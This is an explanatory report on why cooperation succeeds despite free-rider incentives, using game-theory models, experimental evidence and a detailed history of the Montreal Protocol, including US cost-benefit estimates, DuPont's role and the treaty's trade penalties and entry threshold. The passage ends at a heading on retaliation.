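# When coordination succeeds despite incentives to defect: the Montreal Protocol, open-source software, strikes and armies

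## The free-rider problem and the ways out of it

In collective action, several people, firms or states work for something they all want, and each decides separately whether to help. Economists and political scientists study it largely because it so often fails. When a result benefits everybody, including those who did nothing for it, each party has a reason to enjoy the benefit and leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

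Free riding seems as if it should have prevented four well-known cases of cooperation. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments stopped their industries from making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although a country that kept making them would have had the same protection from ultraviolet light as everyone else. Volunteers and companies write open-source software, which anyone may use and alter without paying. Workers give up wages to strike for a raise that will also go to colleagues who kept working. Soldiers hold a line even though any one of them could run, and one soldier rarely decides a battle. How such groups manage to cooperate is a practical question as well as a historical one, because limits on dangerous uses of artificial intelligence may need similar cooperation among states and companies.

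### Why large groups fall short

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even when they are all rational and agree about the goal. Many social scientists had taken it for granted that they would. Olson's short restatement for a dictionary of economics, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets the higher price, including those who paid no dues to the lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. The tariff is a public good for the farmers, meaning a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce.

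Olson allowed for exceptions, which depend mostly on the size of the group. In a very small group, one member may gain so much from the good that it would rather provide it alone than go without. It usually provides too little, and the members with smaller stakes free-ride, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In a somewhat larger group, no member would provide the good alone, but each can see when another stops contributing, and the outcome depends on how they bargain. In a large group, nobody notices a missing contribution, and Olson held that the members will supply nothing unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate inducement. Larger groups are also harder to organise and less likely to contain a few members willing to provide the good between them.

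Olson wrote that a member of a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, and a member of a group of a million gets a millionth. That holds for a fixed sum that the members divide, such as a subsidy, but not for the ozone layer, which protects each person no less because it protects others too. A member's own gain from contributing to such a good stays the same as the group grows. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, shows that when the parties are identical and their efforts add up, the amount they contribute voluntarily stays constant as members join, while the amount that would be best for all of them rises.

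### The problem in numbers

The standard model is the linear public-goods game. Suppose each of ten parties can either contribute to a common project or keep its contribution. Keeping it is worth 5 to that party. Contributing it gives 2 to each of the ten, including the contributor, for a group total of 20.

| Number of others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
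| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 9 | 20 | 23 |

Each party gets 20 if all ten contribute and 5 if none do. A party that defects while the other nine contribute gets 23, which is 18 from their contributions plus the 5 it kept. (To defect is to take the individually tempting action that hurts the group, such as polluting, crossing a picket line or deserting.) Defecting yields 3 more than contributing however many others contribute, because a contributor gives up 5 and gets 2 back. Game theorists therefore say that defection dominates, and they call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma because everyone would still be better off if all cooperated than if all defected.

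*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) gives the general formula. Each of n players starts with y, gives g, and ends with y − g + a × (the sum of all gifts). The dilemma exists whenever a is below 1, so that giving leaves the giver worse off, and n × a is above 1, so that giving benefits the group. In the ten-party example, y is 5 and a is 0.4.

Promises alone do not change these payoffs, so a party that has promised to contribute still gains 3 by breaking its word. For cooperation to succeed, either the payoffs or what the parties know about one another has to change.

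### Four ways to change the game

**Unequal stakes.** Suppose one of the ten cares about the project far more than the rest and gets 6 from each contribution instead of 2. It will contribute even if nobody else does, because 6 is more than the 5 it gives up. The others still keep their 5 and end up with 7 each, one more than the contributor. This is Olson's small-group case. It gets the project started, but the group makes only one contribution when ten would have been best.

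**Selective incentives** are rewards or penalties that reach only those who contribute or only those who don't. A fine of 4 on anyone who keeps would be enough here, because with nine others contributing, keeping would yield 19 and contributing 20. A bonus of 4 for each contributor would work equally well in theory, but someone would have to find 40 to pay for it, whereas a fine that deters everyone costs the members only the upkeep of the system. Olson's examples include the closed shop, in which a worker must join the union to hold the job, and the picket line. Other incentives are gentler. American farm organisations got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates of the cooperatives attached to them, and medical associations offered journals and insurance. The weakness of selective incentives is that enforcement also benefits the whole group, so each member would rather someone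 else did the monitoring and paid for the punishment.

**Repetition.** Now let the ten parties play the same game again and again, with no known last round. They all follow a simple rule: contribute as long as everyone has contributed so far, and after any defection keep for ever. A defector gains 3 today, the difference between 23 and 20. From the next round on it loses 15 each time, the difference between 20 and 5. Write w for how much a party cares about the next round compared with this one. Defection does not pay if

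3 ≤ 15w / (1 − w), which is the same as w ≥ (23 − 20) / (23 − 5), or about 0.17.

That is a low bar. A party that gives tomorrow even a fifth of the weight of today would pass it.

The calculation depends on two demanding conditions. First, the others have to see the defection. If they notice only after five rounds, the defector collects the extra 3 five times before they respond, and the weight it must place on the next round rises from 0.17 to about 0.70. After ten undetected rounds, it is about 0.84. Second, the parties have to believe the threat. Nine loyal members who carry on without the defector still get 18 each, but if they carry out their threat, they get 5, so a shrewd defector may well bet that they will carry on. Even when both conditions hold, repetition only makes cooperation possible. If all ten parties expect the others to cooperate, they will all cooperate in every round,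 and none would gain by defecting.

**Assurance.** Some situations are assurance problems rather than prisoner's dilemmas: each party wants to cooperate if enough others will, and not otherwise. Suppose a project works only if all ten parties contribute, in which case everyone gets 20, and a contribution to an incomplete project is wasted. If the other nine contribute, a party gets 20 by contributing and 5 by keeping its contribution. If even one of the others doesn't, it gets nothing by contributing and still gets 5 by keeping.

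No one is tempted to cheat here, but cooperation can still fail because each party must be confident that all the others will contribute. A party that thinks each of the other nine will contribute with a probability of 90 per cent, independently, should join, since the chance that all nine do is about 39 per cent, and 39 per cent of 20 is more than 5. If the probability for each is 80 per cent, the chance falls to 13 per cent and the party should stay out. The break-even probability is about 86 per cent with nine partners, compared with 25 per cent with only one.

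In many cases, cooperation does not need unanimity, only enough participants to reach a tipping point, beyond which everyone still outside is better off joining. The Montreal Protocol's trade provisions could help create such a point, and strikes often have one.

### Best-shot, summation and weakest-link goods

The assurance example differs from the original game in how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had nearly always assumed that contributions add up. A good that works this way is a summation good. An example is a colleague's leaving present, whose size depends on the total collected. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the level set by the smallest contribution, as when a row of people passes bricks along and the pile moves only as fast as the slowest person can pass them. With a best-shot good,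 only the largest contribution counts. If a street lamp is out, one neighbour's clear report to the council is enough, and more reports add nothing.

Hirshleifer showed that under-supply is milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, and worse for best-shot goods. Nobody can free ride on a weakest-link good, because anyone who slacks reduces it for everyone, including themselves. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part. With a best-shot good, suppose a single contribution gives everyone 20 and further ones add nothing. The contributor ends up with 20, and the nine who waited end up with 25. It is worth contributing if nobody else will, but everyone would rather be one of the nine.

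*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the ranking in laboratory games where players moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

Weakest-link goods depend on the most reluctant member. Varian found that when the effort is harder for some members than for others, adding members makes a summation good more reliable but a weakest-link good less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very hard.

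It is also easy to see a weakest-link problem where there is none. Hirshleifer's example was a low island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of sea dyke, so whether everyone floods depends on the lowest stretch. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, replied that an islander could build a dyke all the way round his own land and stop worrying about his neighbours. This would cost more than a shared dyke, but he would no longer need anyone's consent. Any real case is worth checking for a private alternative of this kind.

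The four successes depend on individual contributions in different ways. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions. A useful program is closer to a best-shot good, because it only has to be written once. A military front is somewhat like a weakest-link good, because an enemy can break through a single gap. A strike usually needs enough workers to take part, but not all of them.

### What people do in the laboratory

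Players in public-goods games tend to give a good deal at first, but most eventually stop. If they cared only about their own money, they would give nothing in a one-round game. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments in which players gave an average of 40 to 60 per cent of what they had in the early rounds. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

Their own experiment tested whether punishment would prevent the slide. Students played ten rounds in groups of four, and each student started every round with 20 tokens. Every token given to the project returned 0.4 tokens to each member. One version had only these rules. In the other, players saw what each member of their group had given and could then pay to cut one another's earnings by 10 per cent per punishment point. Everyone knew which round was the last, so a selfish player would not punish in that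 round and, reasoning backwards, would never punish or give at all.

The players punished each other anyway, and more heavily the further someone's gift fell below the group's average. In groups that stayed together, the average gift in the final round was 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without it. With punishment, 82.5 per cent of those players gave everything they had in that round. Punishment also raised gifts when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that punishers could hardly expect to gain if the people they punished gave more later. Final-round gifts then averaged 12.3 tokens with punishment and 1.9 without it.

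The decline in contributions seems to come from conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute as long as others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced it to the many people who want to match others' contributions, but not quite fully. Each gives slightly less than the others, the others notice, and the average falls. For someone who would rather match others than exploit them, a game with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is an assurance problem, which may be why modest changes in the rules can have such large effects.

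Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group worse off, because it takes resources from both the punisher and the punished. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on the question, which varied 14 features of the game at once across 360 conditions and 7,100 participants. In the main wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. After subtracting what players lost by punishing and being punished, however, groups did worse on average. Their score fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody does. A second wave found a smaller loss, at the edge of statistical significance. The effect varied widely between settings, from a 44 per cent loss to a 43 per cent gain, and the best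 single predictor of it was whether the players could talk to each other.

### Talking and organising

It is surprising that talk affects cooperation at all, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career on this discrepancy, studying common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Unlike with public goods, what one user takes is gone for the others, but users face the same temptation to leave restraint to everybody else. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that anonymous players in laboratory experiments take too much from a shared resource when they cannot communicate, and that just letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings. Ostrom also drew on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world to reject the presumption that governments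 always manage such resources better than the users do.

Her successful cases were mostly local, and it is uncertain whether larger groups can repeat them. Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019), in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, credit these successes to trust, reciprocity and reputation, and argue that all three weaken with scale. Villagers can see who is taking too much water, but nobody can directly watch everyone across many countries. Representatives who negotiate for others may also serve themselves, and the damage may arrive decades after its cause. Jagers and colleagues conclude that large groups generally need help from a third party such as a state, a trade association or a social movement. They do count the Montreal Protocol as a large-scale success.

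*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) works out how much a group can achieve through communication alone, when nobody can force anyone and no money changes hands. The group succeeds if enough of its members act. Success is worth the same to everyone, but the burden of acting varies, and each member knows only their own. In the paper's example, a community event needs three helpers out of ten. Everyone might agree beforehand to draw three names at random, which seems fair, but a chosen member will not turn up if the event is worth 0.5 to them and the burden of helping is 0.8.

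Battaglini and Palfrey describe a "volunteer-based organisation" that avoids this. Members first say whether they are willing to take part. If too few are, the organiser calls off the effort before anyone wastes time on it. If enough are, the organiser randomly picks exactly the number needed. Each person picked then knows that the effort will fail if they drop out, and so has a selfish reason to keep their promise.

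The volunteer scheme can greatly increase the chance of success. In one numerical example, the number of participants needed rises from about 18 in a group of 200 to about 500 in a group of 10,000. Without any organisation, the chance of success is exactly zero in groups of 200 or more, but with the volunteer scheme it is still above 20 per cent in groups of more than 10,000.

Whether Olson's pessimism about large groups is justified, however, depends heavily on how fast the required number of participants grows with the size of the group. Roughly, if a group a thousand times larger needs more than a hundred times as many participants, its chance of success eventually falls towards zero, whether or not it is organised. For societies of tens of millions, Battaglini and Palfrey reach something near Olson's conclusion that only an institution with the power to compel will do. If the required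 number grows more slowly, even an unorganised group will tend to succeed. In the extreme case where one volunteer is enough, success becomes almost certain as the group grows, because somebody in a big enough crowd will find the job almost no burden.

### How much authority stands above the parties

Coordination is decentralised when no higher authority can compel all the parties. The four cases differ widely in how decentralised they are.

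Armies are the most centralised of the four cases. Officers and military courts can punish a soldier who runs, so any account of why soldiers stay has to separate loyalty to comrades from fear of punishment. Unions are in between. They have no police, but they act under labour law, which may protect strikers from dismissal or forbid the strike. Open-source developers rely on copyright law to enforce their licences, but nobody can order an unpaid volunteer to fix a bug.

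A government can generally refuse to sign a treaty, and most treaties let it leave after giving notice. Since no authority stands above states, any penalty for staying out has to come from other governments, which must be willing to accept the losses from imposing it. But there are only about two hundred states, and in most industries a handful account for most production. In Olson's terms this is a small group, in which a single large member may find it worthwhile to act first.

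## Countries that gain by acting alone: the United States and CFCs

The United States was the large member with a reason to act first on the ozone layer. In the mid-1970s it used nearly half of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and very stable compounds that don't burn or poison people. Chemists developed them in 1928 as a safer fluid for refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them into air conditioners, insulating foam, solvents and, above all, aerosol cans. World output of the two main types grew from 544 tonnes in 1934 to 812,522 tonnes in 1974, according to *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003).

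### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

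Although nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, American shoppers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other consumer-goods companies followed. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols. Pump sprays and other propellants were cheap, so the ban cost consumers very little. Canada, Norway and Sweden brought in similar bans.

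The European Community only capped its production capacity and promised to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent. Most Europeans took little interest in the issue, and Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, many made by Imperial Chemical Industries. As a result, production moved towards Europe. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban. Meanwhile the science began to seem less alarming, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols.

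In 1983 the United States nevertheless began asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols too, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans refused. In March 1985, 43 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs but committed them to further negotiations. That spring British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. Atmospheric models had predicted a slow thinning, not a "hole". Scientists did not firmly establish that chlorine was the cause until after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

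The American government was divided. The White House budget office resisted deep cuts, but the EPA wanted them, and the Senate voted 80 to 2 for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and, in time, virtual elimination. In the negotiations, the United States proposed a 95 per cent cut, while the European Community, led by Britain, France and Italy, offered a freeze. More than sixty countries met in Montreal on 8 September 1987, and on 16 September governments signed a compromise that required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and, from 1992, a freeze on halons, which are related chemicals used to fight fires.

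### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein argues that the United States pushed so hard because it expected to gain a great deal, and would have gained even if no other country had cut CFCs. He draws on projections from the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). Amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
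|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the benefits to the United States of acting alone would have been about 65 times the cost. It was like the party in the ten-party game that gets 6 from a contribution worth 5, but with a far wider margin. It still had a strong interest in a treaty, because other countries' cuts were worth another $2,202 billion to it and added nothing to its costs. Acting alone would mostly have delayed ozone loss. By 2100, growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing.

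Most of the benefit is avoided skin cancer. The EPA projected that without controls more than five million Americans would die of skin cancers caused by ozone loss by 2165, and that a 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce the number to 200,000. Because the benefits extend so far into the future, their estimated total value depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce a benefit's value for each year it is delayed. A benefit that arrives in a century counts for 14 per cent of its full value at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, and for less than 1 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. The EPA chose a relatively low rate, which Sunstein says could be seen as a degree of altruism towards future Americans.

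The EPA's long horizon greatly increases its estimate of the benefits. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures through 2060, based on a 1997 Canadian study: 333,500 avoided deaths from skin cancer and total benefits of about $1.1 trillion, against costs of $235 billion. The EPA's estimate of benefits for the United States alone is about three times as large. Its baseline also assumes that governments would never restrict CFCs, even as half the ozone layer disappeared, which is hard to believe.

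The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, went further in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, accusing the agency of grossly overstating the danger, partly because nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. But a treaty that stopped most of the depletion would also have prevented most of that rise, so the lack of a measured rise is weak evidence that the danger was overstated. Some early estimates of ozone loss were too low. In 1991 the head of the EPA announced that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by 4 to 5 per cent in twelve years, compared with 1 to 3 per cent in earlier studies, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*.

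I would not put much weight on the exact totals, but the conclusion that the United States stood to gain holds even if they are far off.

Even if the EPA overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of fifty, they would still exceed the costs, and the cuts turned out cheaper than expected. The agency published its final analysis eleven months after the signing, so the analysis cannot have persuaded anyone to negotiate. But the President's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the dispute inside the administration, and a senior participant called its study a major break.

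Sunstein contrasts these estimates with some for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases. In the shorter version of his article (2008), Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, in 1990 dollars. If the country had met its target alone, the benefits would have been roughly zero. The agreement placed no limits on China or India, and by one prominent estimate it would have lowered temperatures in 2100 by only 0.03 °C. The United States stayed out, while European governments, which had been slow to act on ozone, pressed for action on climate. Sunstein takes this reversal as a sign that perceived national interest mattered more than a general commitment to the environment.

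The Kyoto figures are no more certain than the EPA's. They come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Sunstein uses them only to describe the information American officials had, and he concedes that a lower discount rate and modest changes in other assumptions could raise the benefits dramatically. The figures also apply to one limited agreement, not to the value to the United States of preventing climate change.

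Sunstein's account implies that the United States should have kept acting alone, since it gained so much by doing so, but after 1978 it largely stopped. The EPA proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, industry fought them, and the Reagan administration dropped them. A policy can benefit a country enormously and still stall when its costs fall on a few well-organised firms. The science also looked weaker in those years, which explains part of the delay, and competition probably explains some of the rest. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, sued the EPA and won a settlement that obliged the agency to decide on domestic limits. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to give up CFCs.

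### DuPont and the search for substitutes

The most important of those firms was DuPont, which made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. It had less to lose than those shares suggest. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales, according to Smith (1998), a study of the company's strategy. The aerosol ban had left the industry with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

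In the mid-1970s DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent years arguing that no such evidence existed. In June 1986 two of its own scientists began modelling the effects of rising production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Managers also expected strict American rules if they did nothing. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in September 1986, after the industry alliance it had helped to found had done so.

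Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a commercial motive as well. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large firms had the skill and capital to make them. Buyers could bear the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they had no reason to pay it while ordinary CFCs remained on sale. Only governments could take ordinary CFCs off the market. DuPont's interests therefore partly overlapped with those of environmentalists, but the company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and the EPA wanted ten. Early in 1988 DuPont was still telling senators that severe cuts were unwarranted. In March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

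DuPont probably had not perfected a substitute before the treaty, though European producers suspected that it secretly had. If they were right, the treaty merely ratified a technical change that had already happened. DuPont had indeed identified HFC-134a, later a leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But Maxwell and Briscoe report that all the candidates DuPont had found by the late 1970s were too toxic or too expensive. According to Smith, the company spent nothing on substitutes in the early 1980s, and its spending reached the normal level for its businesses only in 1988, which also makes a secret breakthrough unlikely. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in substitutes.

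To test this, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted the American patents and journal articles that mentioned each year any of the 14 molecules experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared them with a group of hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Patents and articles on the substitutes were flat before 1987 and then rose sharply. Relative to the comparison group, patents rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison molecules, gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

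The timing also counts against a hidden breakthrough. Dugoua found that patents and articles increased gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles. Firms holding back finished inventions would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, causing a spike. Chemists had known most of the molecules on paper for decades, but they still had to test them for toxicity, learn to make them cheaply in bulk and adapt equipment to them.

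The whole increase is harder to credit to the text signed in 1987. The patent comparison runs to 1992, and by then the March 1988 findings, DuPont's announcement and a much stricter agreement in 1990 had given firms further reasons to invest. Dugoua checked one rival explanation, consumer pressure, and found a similar rise for molecules never used in consumer appliances. The other influences are hard to separate from the treaty, and some resulted from it.

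### Whether the cuts would have happened anyway

Even if the treaty stimulated research, it may not have changed how much countries cut CFCs at first. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argued that the reductions of the late 1980s were what one would expect if each country had done what suited it best, given what the others were doing. On that theory, richer countries should cut more, roughly in proportion to national income. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern after allowing for differences such as political freedom. An earlier version, Sandler and Murdoch (1994), *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

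The finding fits a pessimistic result in the theory of treaties. Countries can refuse to join, so a treaty will attract many members only if membership costs them little compared with what they gain from their own cuts. In that case, they would have made most of the cuts without the treaty.

The data behind the finding are in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that most of the emissions figures were imputed estimates, that they overstated the reductions, and that the estimation method itself seemed to create a link with income. The straight-line relationship did not hold with the figures that governments had reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time could respond only to the older data, and that stockpiling may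 have distorted the UN figures. The first point is reasonable as a claim about what governments believed, but it does not show how much they cut emissions.

Early cuts are also ambiguous evidence, because governments and firms that expect binding limits have a reason to start before the limits apply. They may also have a reason to raise output first, since the treaty measured cuts from 1986 production and a country that produced more that year would be allowed to produce more afterwards. Auffhammer and colleagues found that world output of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, then rose by about 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987. Their model attributes some of the rise to producers positioning themselves for the negotiations. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because it covers only five years and treats all countries except the United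 States as one group. But output was plainly not already falling in the years just before the treaty.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to estimate what would have happened without any treaty. They studied 29 countries between 1976 and 1988, when governments knew of the danger but had no agreement, and found that CFC production per person rose with income until income reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars. Only the United States and Canada were above that level. Projecting this pattern forward, they estimated that world production would have grown to between 2.3 and 2.8 times its 1988 level by 2050. Thirteen years of data are a weak basis for a six-decade projection, particularly since new evidence of ozone loss would probably have changed some governments' minds. Still, the projection suggests that both sides could be partly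 right, because it shows the richest countries ending CFC production by about 2020 even without a treaty, while production in the poorest group keeps growing.

Murdoch and Sandler's test also covers only the first and easiest step. Companies could make large initial cuts in CFC use by recycling CFCs, plugging leaks and replacing aerosol propellants. In London in 1990, governments agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. They later brought the deadline forward to 1996 for rich countries, while developing countries had until 2010. Dugoua argues that the modest first target made the later ones possible because it led firms to develop substitutes, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts.

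Sunstein concludes that ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma and that "There was no incentive to defect." For the United States, the EPA's figures support the first claim better than the second. They compare American cuts with no cuts by anyone. They don't show whether the United States would gain by cutting when everybody else was already cutting, which is the comparison a free rider would make. Contrary to Sunstein's suggestion, the United States had also not already done what the treaty required. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosols, and the 1986 baseline gave Americans no credit for their earlier ban.

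Other countries were in a different position. *Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found no sign that countries declined to ratify in order to free ride, which supports Sunstein on ratification. But ratifying a treaty is easier than giving up a useful chemical. European governments had wanted only a freeze. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. Both expected to need many more refrigerators, and the cancers that dominated the American estimates mainly threaten people with light skin. The treaty allowed developing countries to increase their CFC use for ten years before cutting it. Its members also used trade restrictions and, from 1990, side payments (money that makes joining worthwhile) to bring these countries in and keep factories from moving outside the agreement.

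## Trade bans, entry thresholds and payments in the Montreal Protocol

A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could benefit from the members' cuts without making its own, and could hope to attract their factories. As members cut production, customers could turn to countries with no limits for CFCs or refrigerators that contained them, a shift economists call leakage. To make staying out less attractive, the negotiators restricted trade with non-members. They also wrote the treaty so that no country had to make cuts until enough countries had joined. These rules were not enough to persuade India and China, which wanted help with the costs.

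### The rules of 1987

The original trade rules, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), came into force in stages. Members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Within three years they had to list products containing the chemicals. A year after the list became final, members that had not formally objected to it had to ban imports of those products from non-members too. Within five years members had to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent.

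From 1993 developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Richer members still could, but the treaty discouraged these sales indirectly. It limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from that year members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A rich country that sold 1,000 tonnes to a non-member would have to use 1,000 tonnes less at home.

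Members also promised not to subsidise exports of CFC-making equipment to non-members. A non-member could escape the import bans if it met the same limits as members and reported its data, so the bans penalised countries for polluting, not simply for refusing to sign. A rich country could not gain extra time by joining late, since it had to meet at once whatever limits already applied to the others.

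The treaty could take effect only once at least eleven countries had ratified (formally accepted) it and those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, and the United States followed in April. By the end of the year 29 countries and the European Community had joined, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

### How trade penalties create a tipping point

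*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a simple model to show why such rules can work. The model has tariffs instead of a ban on particular chemicals, but the paper applies the same reasoning to the Montreal Protocol.

This section uses the ten-party game from the start of this report, with N = 10 countries as the parties. A country that continues to pollute keeps α = 5. One that cuts its emissions gives β = 2 to each of the ten countries, itself included, so cutting leaves it worse off by α − β = 3.

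Now suppose that every country also trades with every other. What it earns from each partner depends on who imposes a tariff:

- b is what it earns when neither imposes one;
- a is what it earns when it taxes the partner's goods and the partner doesn't tax its own;
- d is what it earns when the partner taxes its goods and it doesn't respond.

The order is a > b > d. A country can gain from a one-sided tariff because foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep their sales.

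Members of the treaty cut their emissions, trade freely with one another and tax imports from everyone else. Non-members go on polluting and, for the moment, don't retaliate. If k other countries have already joined, the next one gets

β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1) by joining, and

α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + dk by staying out.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gain from joining = (b − d)k + (a − b)(N − k − 1) − (α − β).

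The country escapes a tariff from each of the k members, earns a little by taxing each remaining outsider, and bears the net burden of cutting its emissions. The gain is zero when

k = [(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)].

If escaping a tariff is worth more than imposing one, a country gains by joining whenever more than this number of countries have already joined. For example, if imposing a tariff is worth 0.1 per partner (a − b) and escaping one is worth 0.6 (b − d), the tipping point is (3 − 0.9) / (0.6 − 0.1), or 4.2.

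| Other countries already in | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 2.4 |

The fifth country would lose slightly by joining four others, but the sixth would gain by joining five, and every later one would gain more. Two outcomes are stable. If nobody has joined, the first to join would lose 2.1, so nobody does. If all ten have joined, any country that left would lose 2.4, so they all stay. All ten are far better off when all have joined, because each gets 20 from the cuts instead of 5. Their trade is also unchanged, because there are no outsiders to tax.

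Trade penalties do not always have this effect. If escaping a tariff were worth less than a third of a unit per partner, even the last country would lose by joining the other nine, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. If a tariff were very profitable to impose, joining could be worthwhile even for the first country. With other values, a few countries would join and the rest would stay out.

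An entry threshold solves the problem of who goes first. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until six of the ten countries have ratified. A country that ratifies early loses nothing, because it doesn't have to cut emissions or impose tariffs until five others must do the same. Once six are bound, the remaining four gain by joining. Ratifying may therefore help a country and can't hurt it, whereas joining a treaty that binds its members from the first day could. The threshold has to be high enough to reach the tipping point, but if it required all ten countries, a single reluctant government could block the treaty.

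The Montreal threshold was based on consumption as well as the number of countries, which makes sense when some countries use far more CFCs than others. Barrett and Dannenberg think the negotiators chose it with the tipping point in mind. But the treaty contains no explanation of the two-thirds figure, and a tipping point would have been hard to calculate in 1987, when nobody knew what the substitutes would cost.

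### Retaliation, and why there was so little of it

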